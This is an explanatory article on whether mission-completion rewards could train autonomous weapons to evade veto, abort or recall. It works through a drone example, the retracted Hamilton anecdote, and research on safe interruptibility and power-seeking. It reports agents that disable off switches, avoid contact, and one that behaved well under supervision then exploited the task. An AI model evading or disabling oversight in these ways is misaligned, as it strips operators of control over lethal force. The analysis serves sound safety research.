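# Mission-completion rewards and whether autonomous weapons would evade recall or veto

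## What do veto, abort and recall mean for an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some follow fixed rules, while others could run on a learned agent, which is software that learned its behaviour by trial and error, usually in a simulator, by collecting points for good results. The obvious result to reward in a weapon is a completed mission, but a weapon that obeys an order to hold fire or come home then forfeits the points. This raises the question of whether training could produce a weapon that ignores the order, stays out of contact, or attacks the people and equipment that transmit it. An American colonel made the question famous in 2023 with a story about a drone, but he withdrew the story within two weeks.

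Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its function, not its appearance. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely operated drone may leave every targeting decision to a person, while an autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. The person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition, in which sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed and the weapon compares these with a stored target profile. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers mines and blinding lasers, ended a review conference in Geneva with no binding rules and two more years of work ahead.

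### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists classify these weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of selecting and attacking a target. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban, gives the usual definitions. A human-in-the-loop weapon attacks only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input.

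How a veto works depends on what the weapon does when it receives no response from the operator. If the operator is in the loop, the weapon needs approval to attack, so a failed radio has the same effect as vetoing every attack. If the operator is on the loop, the weapon attacks unless the operator objects, so attacks go ahead when the radio fails.

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but is designed so that people can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from the legal and policy forum Just Security, roughly matches semi-autonomous with "in the loop" and operator-supervised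 with "on the loop". The match is only rough because some "fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous, even though they need nothing more from their operator after launch.

The same weapon can also move between arrangements. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call to engage or abort, which, as Just Security points out, puts the human in the loop. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can track, Horowitz writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

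Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, would drop the loop terms. The directive doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop," and he says the drafters left it out on purpose. They required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a commander can meet that requirement by exercising judgment only before launch. Outlook India adds that the loop terms are not agreed legal classes. They are still useful for identifying the point at which a human can refuse an action, and that point may be moving. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, which envisions a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the shift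 comes, control will depend less on the weapon needing human approval to act and more on it obeying a human veto.

### Three commands

The directive's glossary defines none of the words veto, abort and recall. Timing separates them well enough.

A veto is an operator's refusal of an attack that the weapon has proposed or is about to make. To comply, the weapon only has to refrain from that attack. It keeps flying and may propose another target a minute later, so a veto rules out one target without ending the mission.

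An abort stops an attack already under way, and there is a last moment at which the weapon can still break off. *Multiservice Codes Applicable to Flight Test* defines "abort", a radio code word used by US aircrews, as a directive to end an attack before weapons release, although crews may also use the word to call off a whole mission. A loitering munition, which waits in the air for a target and then dives into it, releases nothing, so its last moment to abort falls somewhere in the dive. Operators of earlier versions of one such munition, the Switchblade 600, had to give up control at that stage, according to Just Security.

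A recall is a command to give up the mission and return, loiter or disarm. It can arrive before the weapon has found any target. To comply, the weapon must carry out a different task as well as refrain from attacking. For an agent that earns points per target, a recall could lose more points than any other command, because the agent gives up the points from every remaining target.

AI researchers use the wider term "interruption" for any case in which a human or a supervising system replaces the agent's chosen action. Veto, abort and recall are all interruptions, and so is an automatic cut-off that happens without a human command. Under a similar U.S. Department of Defense requirement, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

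### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which software learns from a score. At each step the software, called the agent, is in some state. For a drone, the state might include its position, its fuel, what the camera has found, whether the radio link works and whether the operator has just refused an attack. The agent then takes an action, such as turning, proposing a target or firing. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions, usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. After each action, the simulator produces a new state and a numerical reward. One run, from launch to the end of the mission, is an episode. Over many thousands or millions of episodes, the training program adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

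What counts is the total over the episode, and designers usually shrink rewards that arrive later. This is discounting. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the training program pushes up the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. At γ = 0.99, ten points that arrive after a delay of a hundred steps count for about 3.7. Discounting therefore softens the cost of a recall, which takes away later targets, more than it softens the cost of a veto at the moment of firing.

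Suppose that a drone earns 10 points for destroying an air-defence site, that its operator vetoes one attack in five, and that the drone can evade the veto at a loss of 1 point. A veto affects the drone's training only by withholding the 10 points, since nobody has programmed it to dislike vetoes. Whether evasion increases its average reward depends heavily on whether the designers still award the 10 points for destroying a site after the operator has vetoed the attack.

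All this scoring happens during training. Before a weapon enters service, its developers usually freeze the policy, which means the values in the network stop changing. A frozen policy receives no points for destroying a target. It repeats whatever scored well in the simulator. The useful question is therefore whether evading commands raised the score during training, in situations similar enough to those the weapon later meets.

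One exception is an agent that plans as it goes, searching for the actions that score highest on a stored objective, so it still uses that objective after training ends. Another would be a weapon that kept learning in service. The U.S. Department of Defense requires new testing of changes made after a system's initial operational tests, so software that changed on every sortie would need constant retesting.

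### Colonel Hamilton's drone

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May 2023. *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* (The War Zone, 2023) reprinted the Society's summary of his talk. Hamilton said that in a simulated test, an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. Training had reinforced destroying the sites. Sometimes the operator told the drone not to attack a threat it had identified, but "it got its points by killing that threat", Hamilton said, so in the simulation it killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone began to destroy the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

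The story spread quickly. PolitiFact's *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (Tuquero, 2023) records that the Society updated its page on 2 June to say that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the "rogue AI drone simulation" was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, as saying that the Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that the colonel's remarks seemed to have been taken out of context.

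Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners may have run, and never learned who outside the military had devised the thought experiment. The War Zone wondered how much the headquarters press office would know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida air base where Hamilton worked. But because the only witness says it did not happen, the story is not evidence of how any real system behaves.

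Hamilton did not withdraw the claim behind the anecdote. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to "in order to realize that this is a plausible outcome". That claim is about what rewards do in training, and its truth does not depend on the anecdote.

The story has gaps even as a thought experiment. The War Zone asked why the designers would only deduct points for attacks on friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks outright, for instance with geofencing, which bars a system from acting in set areas. The set-up has two more gaps, which neither Hamilton nor the fact-checkers mention. First, if the drone needed a human "go" for each attack, it could get no more permissions or points after killing the operator. It would have an incentive to kill the operator only if it could fire unless told no. That would put the human on the loop, whereas the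 Society's summary suggests a human in the loop. Second, the simulator must have contained an operator and a tower that the drone could hit, and hitting them must have stopped the vetoes, because training cannot discover a tactic that the simulator can't represent.

The outcome is still possible, but it depends on choices that engineers control. The reasoning about incentives in the story's second half is also sound. A penalty for killing the operator left the reward for destroying refused targets unchanged, so the imagined training produced another way to get that reward.

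### Why a weapon might fail to stop

Someone who watches a weapon fly on after a stop command cannot tell from that alone what went wrong.

A weapon that continues after an abort command may not have received it. The U.S. Department of Defense lists degraded communications, jamming and software errors among the causes of weapon failure, and any of them can stop the command between the operator's console and the weapon's controls. The weapon's next action depends on its lost-link default, which is whether its makers have set it to continue, loiter, return or disarm when it loses contact.

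A weapon may also lack a communications link because its makers designed it to work without one. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile with AI targeting, for use where communications do not work. A commander authorises the attack, an operator launches the missile, and its seeker finds a target, but nobody can overrule it after launch. He considers this acceptable because accountable people made the decision beforehand. Weapons that reportedly attacked without a link, such as the Russian V2U drone that Just Security describes, raise the same question of whether to design weapons that nobody can overrule after launch. Outlook India notes that a drone that can fly through jamming is different, because it may navigate by itself and still require an operator to approve the target.

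The remaining possibility is that the weapon learned in training that stopping reduces its reward. The command arrives and the weapon is able to comply, but its policy still selects actions that continue the attack, because those actions scored higher in the simulator. It might also act earlier to keep the command from getting through. This is the only case in which the failure comes from the agent's incentives, since a jammed drone or a missile without a receiver has no such reason to resist its operator. The incentive is instrumental, meaning that the agent resists only because doing so helps it obtain the reward. The drone in Hamilton's story, for example, scored nothing for destroying the tower itself.

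A stronger radio helps against jamming but not against a policy that has learned to avoid contact. The two could be hard to tell apart. If contact regularly led to vetoes in training, a policy might learn to favour routes with poor reception, and investigators would later see what looked like an ordinary lost link. This is conjecture, not a reported case. To distinguish it from jamming, investigators would need training records showing what the designers scored and whether the simulated drone drifted out of range more often when a veto was likely.

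## When does a mission reward make it pay to avoid a veto?

A short calculation shows when training would favour a policy that evades vetoes. Take the drone that earns 10 points for destroying an air-defence site, and call the reward R, the probability of a veto q and the cost of evasion c. An obedient drone destroys the site only when the operator allows it, so over many missions it averages (1 − q)R. A drone that evades every veto always destroys the site and always pays the cost, so it averages R − c. Evasion scores higher when R − c is greater than (1 − q)R, which simplifies to

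qR > c

A drone that earns a reward R for completing its mission gets more reward on average by evading vetoes when qR > c, where q is the chance of a veto and c is the reward it loses by evading. With invented values of R = 10, q = 0.2 and c = 1, the drone averages 8 if it obeys and 9 if it evades. This assumes that every attack that goes ahead succeeds.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) considered nearly the same problem in *The Off-Switch Game*, where a robot can either wait for a human's permission or act at once. If the human answers at random, regardless of how good the action is, a robot with a worthwhile action never gains by waiting. They left the robot's loss from disabling the off switch to future work, and adding that loss gives the inequality above. A veto looks just as arbitrary under the mission reward, because a destroyed site earns 10 points whether or not the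 operator had a good reason to refuse.

None of this requires the drone to form an intention, although in the conference summary of Colonel Hamilton's talk, which the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, the AI "decided" that refusals "were interfering with its higher mission". If both kinds of behaviour occur often enough in the simulator, the training program strengthens whichever has the higher average score. An obedient drone scores either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 4, so after 100 missions its average is typically within about 0.4 of the true value. A gap of one point would show up within a few hundred runs.

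Small changes can reverse the result. The weapon no longer gains by evading a veto if evasion subtracts more than 2 points, if the operator vetoes fewer than one attack in ten, or if the site is worth less than 5 points. Awkwardly, the more often an operator uses the veto, the more the weapon gains by evading it.

Evasion can also raise the reward at some sites even when the average veto rate is too low to make it worthwhile everywhere. Suppose that half the sites are near homes, and that the operator vetoes 40% of the attacks on those and none of the others, so the overall rate is still one in five. Suppose also that evasion now reduces the reward by 3 points. A drone that evades on every mission averages 7 points, less than the 8 it would average by obeying. A drone that evades only near homes loses 3 points there instead of an average of 4, and it averages 8.5 overall. If the policy can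 observe whatever makes a veto likely, training can favour evasion in the cases where people most need the veto to work.

Evasion is also less worthwhile long before the drone reaches the site, because discounting shrinks the later reward but not the points lost by evading. At γ = 0.99, evading 100 steps before the strike gains about 0.7 points and loses 1, so it is worthwhile only within the last 68 steps. With three sites still to attack and no discounting, a recall loses the drone 30 points, so evading at a loss of 1 point is worthwhile even if recalls come on only one mission in twenty.

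### Three ways to evade a veto

The inequality covers ignoring the command, avoiding contact and disabling the veto, although the cost differs between them.

A drone that ignores the command receives the veto and attacks anyway. Unless the designers penalize this separately, c is 0 and the drone averages 10. Training does not have to discover this behavior, because a policy responds to a veto only if it has learned to, and this reward does not train it to respond.

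A drone that avoids radio contact with its operator cannot receive a veto. Avoiding contact may take extra time or fuel, which the example counts as a 1-point penalty. But for a weapon that attacks air defences, it could be a net benefit, because a route that hides the drone from enemy radar may also block its operator's radio signal. Training would then favour that route even if the operator never vetoed anything. The operator would lose the ability to veto even though the drone had no incentive to evade vetoes as such.

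Disabling the veto means interfering with the people or equipment that issue it or carry it out, as Hamilton's imagined drone did. In the running example, the drone loses 1 point for doing this, so it averages 9 points.

### Why adding penalties one at a time fails

Suppose the designers notice that the drone attacks after a veto, and they subtract P points each time. A drone that ignores vetoes then averages 10 − 0.2P, which falls below the 8 for obeying once P exceeds 10. The penalty deters the drone from ignoring vetoes, but it doesn't apply to a drone that never receives one. The table shows average scores per mission as the designers add two penalties of 12 points each.

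| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty for attacking after a received veto | Second penalty, for disabling the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ignores the veto | 10 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Disables the veto | 9 | 9 | −3 |
| Avoids contact | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Obeying is never the highest-scoring row. Each penalty subtracts points for one behaviour but doesn't change the 2 points the drone gains by escaping vetoes. The drone still scores higher by escaping if any method loses it fewer than 2 points, so the designers have to make every available method lose it more than 2. In Hamilton's story, the drone escaped vetoes by attacking the tower, which the penalty did not cover.

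The first penalty also makes the problem harder to see, because one of the two best-scoring behaviours is then to drift out of contact, which looks like an ordinary lost link. Without the penalty, the best-scoring drone disobeys openly, and anyone can tell by comparing the radio log with the strikes.

The designers could instead penalise every loss of contact, and in the example any penalty over 1 point would be enough. But jamming also cuts contact, so the penalty would train the drone to avoid jammed areas, which may be where the air-defence sites are. To penalise only deliberate avoidance, the simulator would have to detect it, and in a learned policy there may be no clear line between avoiding the operator and choosing a convenient route.

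### The argument for goals in general

The drone illustrates an older argument. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, even if its goals were harmless. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained self-protection by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, a line Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat. The idea that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps is called instrumental convergence.

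Russell's line needs adjusting for weapons. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so its mission reward gives it no reason to survive beyond that moment. But the reward does give it an incentive to remain able to finish the mission, which can conflict with a recall because the munition cannot hit the target once it has returned.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned instrumental convergence into a set of theorems. They took an environment with a finite number of states and actions, varied the reward function, and asked what the best possible policy would do under each one. They defined an agent's power in a state s as

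POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − r(s)]

Here V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent could obtain starting from s, and r(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot influence. E is the average over the reward functions under consideration, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore the agent's ability to do well under many different reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state then has power 1/2, because the agent can only collect that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

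The main results come from counting reward functions. If an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign those four rewards. In the rest, a policy that maximises long-run average reward avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this and concluded that such policies tend to avoid shutdown when the agent cannot leave that state. Similarly, most reward functions for Pac-Man favour staying alive over dying immediately, although most do not resemble the game's real score.

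These theorems are about optimal policies, which training rarely finds. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not proved that real agents will seek power. Even an optimal policy does not always seek power. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal for only a third of random rewards. Their count also gives every shuffle equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards with a purpose. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to cases where only some reward functions are plausible. In his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he wrote that researchers who disagreed about instrumental convergence should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to do it. For a weapon with a trained policy, the probability that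 it learns to seek power matters more.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the number of shuffled versions of an agent's values that favour staying on is weak evidence of what the agent will do, because an agent whose values favour shutdown acts on those values. The count also depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. The same theorems then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Recall raises a similar problem. A modeller could treat a drone's return to base as a dead end or as the start of many further missions, and the theorems could then give opposite answers.

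Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent reach a goal from what the agent will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a good reply to the claim he disputes, that AI systems will disempower humanity, but it is less reassuring about the drone. If the designers score only destroyed sites, nothing else in the reward can offset the 10 points. Thorstad accepts that rewards can go badly wrong when designers have to reduce what they want to a simple instruction.

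But the theorems and the objections to them settle little about the drone. The theorems help most when nobody knows what reward an agent will have, whereas a weapon's designers wrote its reward and can check the inequality with their own numbers.

### What has to be true for evasion to pay

The inequality predicts evasion only under four conditions, and engineers have some control over each of them.

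A mission reward favors evasion only if vetoes occur in training or the drone plans ahead and foresees them. In a simulator without vetoes, q is 0, so obeying averages 10 and evading averages 9, and training discourages evasion. Leaving vetoes out of training is still not a safe way to build a weapon, because the policy doesn't learn to stop for one. Something other than the policy would have to enforce the command.

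The drone must also be able to affect the veto. If a separate circuit locks the weapon whenever a veto arrives, the policy cannot ignore the veto, but it may still avoid contact. If the weapon needs approval for every attack, avoiding contact means never attacking, and the drone averages −1 instead of 9. That removes the incentive to break the link, but the drone may still be able to influence the operator's answer. If the operator decides from images that the drone chooses to send, a drone that got every request approved would gain the same 2 points as one that escaped every veto. This follows from the arithmetic and is not a reported case.

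Another condition is that the simulator awards points for a site the drone destroys despite a veto. If it withholds the 10 points whenever the operator has refused, whether or not the drone received the message, a drone that avoids contact or disables the veto averages 7, compared with 8 for obeying. Ignoring the veto also averages 8, so even a small penalty would make obeying the better choice. Withholding the points does more than the two penalties in the table because it removes the gain from every kind of evasion. However, some kinds of evasion prevent the operator from issuing a veto, so the simulator would have to score the drone by what the operator would have decided. Designers can do that with a simulated operator whose rules they wrote, but it is much harder with a real one.

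Finally, training or planning has to find the evasive action. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomically large number of actions, in which only one action leads to each of two particular states. An agent that explores at random would almost certainly never find those states, however valuable they were. Disabling a veto could be similarly hard to find if it took a long sequence of steps that earned no reward along the way. Avoiding contact is easier to find, because a slightly worse radio link may already mean slightly fewer vetoes, so training can improve on it gradually. Simple agents do find such tricks. Thorstad recounts how an agent that lost reward for every unwatered tomato it could see learned to put a bucket over its head.

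If the drone never finds the evasive action during training, it obeys even though evasion would score more. That obedience is fragile, since a drone that trains longer or plans ahead might find the action. Obedience also depends on the training algorithm, because some algorithms keep interruptions from affecting what the drone learns.

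## Which training algorithms learn to avoid being interrupted?

A drone may not learn to evade vetoes, even when evasion scores higher on average than obedience and the drone tries both thousands of times. The outcome depends on what the training algorithm estimates. Some algorithms push the policy towards whatever earned the most. Others estimate what each action would earn if nobody ever overrode the drone, so vetoes don't affect what it learns. Two developers could therefore use the same reward and the same simulated operator and end up with drones that treat the veto differently.

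### What "safely interruptible" means

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This reduces the reward the robot gets from working outdoors, so it learns to stay inside and sort. The designers gave it a correct reward, but it still learned the wrong behaviour because it treated the interruptions as part of the task.

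Their answer is to treat an interruption as a change to the agent and not as an event in the world. While the interruption lasts, a different policy picks the agent's actions. Write π for the agent's own policy and π_INT for the policy that the operator imposes. Let I(s) be the chance that state s triggers an interruption, and θ the chance that the system then carries it out. The agent takes action a in state s with probability

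θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s)

An agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, θ can rise to 1 during training while π still approaches the policy that would earn the most without interruptions. This means the gap V*(h) − V^π(h) must shrink to zero. Here h is the agent's history so far, including interruptions, V* is the most it could earn from that point if nobody interrupted it again, and V^π is what its own policy would earn. The agent ends up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again, even if it has been interrupted many times.

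A safely interruptible drone has not learned to avoid vetoes, but it has not learned to obey them either, so something other than its learned policy must still stop it from firing.

### Why Q-learning ignores a veto and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are textbook algorithms that differ in a single term. Each keeps a table of values Q(s, a), where an entry estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry a fraction α of the way towards a fresh estimate. With r for the reward just received and s′ for the next state, Q-learning uses

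Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′. Sarsa uses

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action that the agent really takes next.

Suppose the drone from the earlier example can either fly straight to the air-defence site or evade the veto on the way, and that after a veto the system makes it hold fire whatever its policy chose. Without discounting, Q-learning values flying straight at 10 and evading at 9. Vetoes don't affect these values because Q-learning uses the best action available on arrival, which is firing. Sarsa uses the action the drone actually took on arrival, and on the straight route it fired four times in five. Sarsa therefore values flying straight at 8 and evading at 9, so the drone learns to evade.

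Orseau and Armstrong prove with a small example that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. An agent can earn 1 point a step by passing through a state where the operator sometimes overrides it, or 0.9 by staying away. Once the operator overrides it at least half the time, staying away earns more, and Sarsa learns to stay away. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its update, a′, from the agent's own policy even when the operator has imposed a different action. The estimate then excludes the interruptions, as it does in Q-learning.

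Q-learning is unaffected by the veto only if the training log records the action the drone carried out, which was to hold fire. If the log instead records "fire", the action the policy chose, the locked trigger becomes part of the environment. Firing after a straight approach then earns 10 points only four times in five, so the straight route is worth 8 again and Q-learning also learns to evade. This follows from the update rule, and a developer could log the wrong action without noticing.

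### What the theorem covers

The proof for Q-learning needs conditions that are standard in this field. The agent keeps a table over a finite number of states and actions, and it can get from any state to any other. Rewards are bounded. The learning rate α shrinks slowly enough that its values add up to infinity, but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. The agent keeps trying every action in every state however often people interrupt it, but it explores at random less over time, and θ approaches 1. The proof does not cover a policy that runs on a neural network and reads camera images.

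The condition on θ means that some interruptions must fail during training. If the operator vetoed every attack near a hospital and the system always complied, Q-learning would get no data on the reward for firing there, and its estimates could stay wrong. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong offer, θ after t steps is 1 − c′/log t, where c′ is at most 1. At c′ = 1, the system would still skip about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. That is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable in the override on a live aircraft.

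Developers can avoid the problem in a weapon with a frozen policy by training it without interruptions and adding the override afterwards. The choice of algorithm matters if the training data includes interruptions. This could happen if developers simulate an operator to teach a drone what to do after a veto, or if a safety pilot takes over during test flights.

Newspapers reported the result as "Google's big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) call that misleading in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, because anyone can install a kill switch and the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. Yudkowsky adds in *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry last edited in 2017, that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does nothing about an agent that foresees its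 first one. A drone that plans ahead with a model of its operator could compare 8 points with 9 before its first veto.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an ideal planner, one that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible in a weaker, averaged sense. They offer this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. But their planner predicts the results of its actions without accounting for the possibility that somebody else might choose those actions. A planner whose model of the world includes the operator, the radio and the trigger lock would account for that possibility, so the proof does not apply to it. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still stands for the planners that people worry about.

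### The off-switch grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a small test. An agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Its path runs through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can switch off the interruption by taking a detour to press a button. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing interrupts the agent, while the detour takes 12 steps and earns 38.

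Avoiding the interruption lowers the score by 4 points, while being interrupted lowers it from 42 to −100. The direct route averages −29 and the detour always scores 38, so the incentive to avoid interruption is much stronger in the grid than in the drone case. An algorithm that optimizes for reward should press the button.

Leike and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2017) tested two agents and reported that one learned to avoid interruption. A2C, which adjusts a policy directly towards actions that earned more than expected, learned to disable the off switch. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, went straight to the goal without disabling it. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps with each of 20 random seeds and excluded the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow's result suggests that what Orseau and Armstrong proved for tabular Q-learning can carry over to a neural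 network, at least on a grid this size.

Rainbow normally learns from the rewards of several steps at a time, but Leike and colleagues turned that setting off because it makes the algorithm behave partly like Sarsa. In another of their grids, an agent that learned from three steps at a time quickly detected a disturbance to its own actions that the single-step version missed. A developer who turned the setting back on to speed up training might therefore bring back some of the incentive to avoid interruptions. This is an inference, since Leike and colleagues report no such run on the off-switch grid.

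### The chosen action and the executed action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put all of this into one framework. They take the usual model of reinforcement learning, with its states, actions and rewards, and add a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Normally that is just π(a|s), because the agent does what its policy picks. A veto, a safety filter, a broken actuator and a software fault all make the executed action differ from the chosen one. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

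In the ordinary model, several ways of stating the goal of training lead to the same best policy, but they can lead to different ones when the executed action can differ from the chosen one. Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms, including Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy. Virtual Sarsa learns using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the system executed. The evolution strategy tries many slightly different policies and moves towards those with the highest total score, without looking at individual steps. They ran all four algorithms on the off-switch grid and on a second grid, described below, in which an agent can damage its own control by drinking whisky.

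| Algorithm | What training aims at | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best policy if the system executed every chosen action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Good choices now, given that overrides may come later | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | The highest reward collected in practice | Yes | No |

The figures show 15 training runs per algorithm, though an appendix gives 10, and all runs of a given algorithm ended in the same behaviour. Virtual Sarsa was less stable than the table suggests. Late in training, its tendency to disable the switch rose slowly, and individual runs alternated between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to their fixed learning rate.

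In these results, an algorithm's tendency to avoid interruption depends on whether its estimate of future reward includes the overrides. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. That explanation doesn't fit Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy but still left the switch alone.

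Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two ways an agent can avoid an override. It can steer towards situations where overrides are rarer; a drone, for example, could fly where radio reception is poor. It can also choose actions that don't trigger the override; a drone could make proposals that the operator tends to approve. Empirical Sarsa gives an agent an incentive only to steer, because it accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. The evolution strategy gives an agent both incentives. In a test where a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act, the agent trained with the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the task afterwards.

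### The resilience trade-off

In the whisky grid, which Leike and colleagues also designed, a gold coin is worth 50 points and a flask of whisky on the way is worth 5. An agent that drinks the whisky makes 90% of its moves at random from then on and may take a very long time to find the gold. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it every time. Both algorithms valued the position after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the coin, the same assumption that led their agents not to tamper with the off switch. Langlois and Everitt found that none of the four algorithms behaved correctly in both grids.

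A damaged control surface can make a drone do something other than what its policy chose, and so can a jammer that cuts its link and triggers a default return home. In the training data, both can look like an operator's override. A developer who wants the drone to protect its controls and route around jammers therefore has a reason to pick an algorithm that learns from the gap between chosen and executed actions, but that algorithm also gives the drone an incentive to avoid the veto. This is an inference from experiments on two small grids, none of which trained a weapon. Buyers ask for resistance to jamming and can test for it, but they don't ask about a learned tendency to avoid vetoes and can't test for one.

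The developer can avoid most of the trade-off by choosing how to log each kind of event. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would have avoided the whisky if it had learned from the action its policy chose, so that the random stumbling counted as part of the environment. In a simulator, the developer can distinguish vetoes from damage, and could log a veto as a replaced action and damage as an effect of the environment. Q-learning would then learn to avoid jammers but not vetoes. This method works only when the override depends on what the policy would do in the current state, and not when a supervisor inspects the whole policy. It would also be harder to use with logs from real flights, where a recall and a return triggered by jamming may look identical.

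### Where PPO probably falls

Researchers who train simulated drones commonly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, instead of Q-learning or Sarsa. PPO runs the current policy, compares the reward that followed each action with the reward a second network had predicted, and makes actions that did better than predicted more likely. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

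Whether PPO learns to avoid interruptions is less settled than the literature sometimes suggests. Orseau and Armstrong wrote only that it was unclear whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. A year later, Leike and colleagues cited them but went further, listing policy gradient among the algorithms that are not safely interruptible. The nearest experimental evidence comes from A2C, an algorithm in the same family as PPO, which pressed the button that disables interruption, but that test covered only one agent on one grid.

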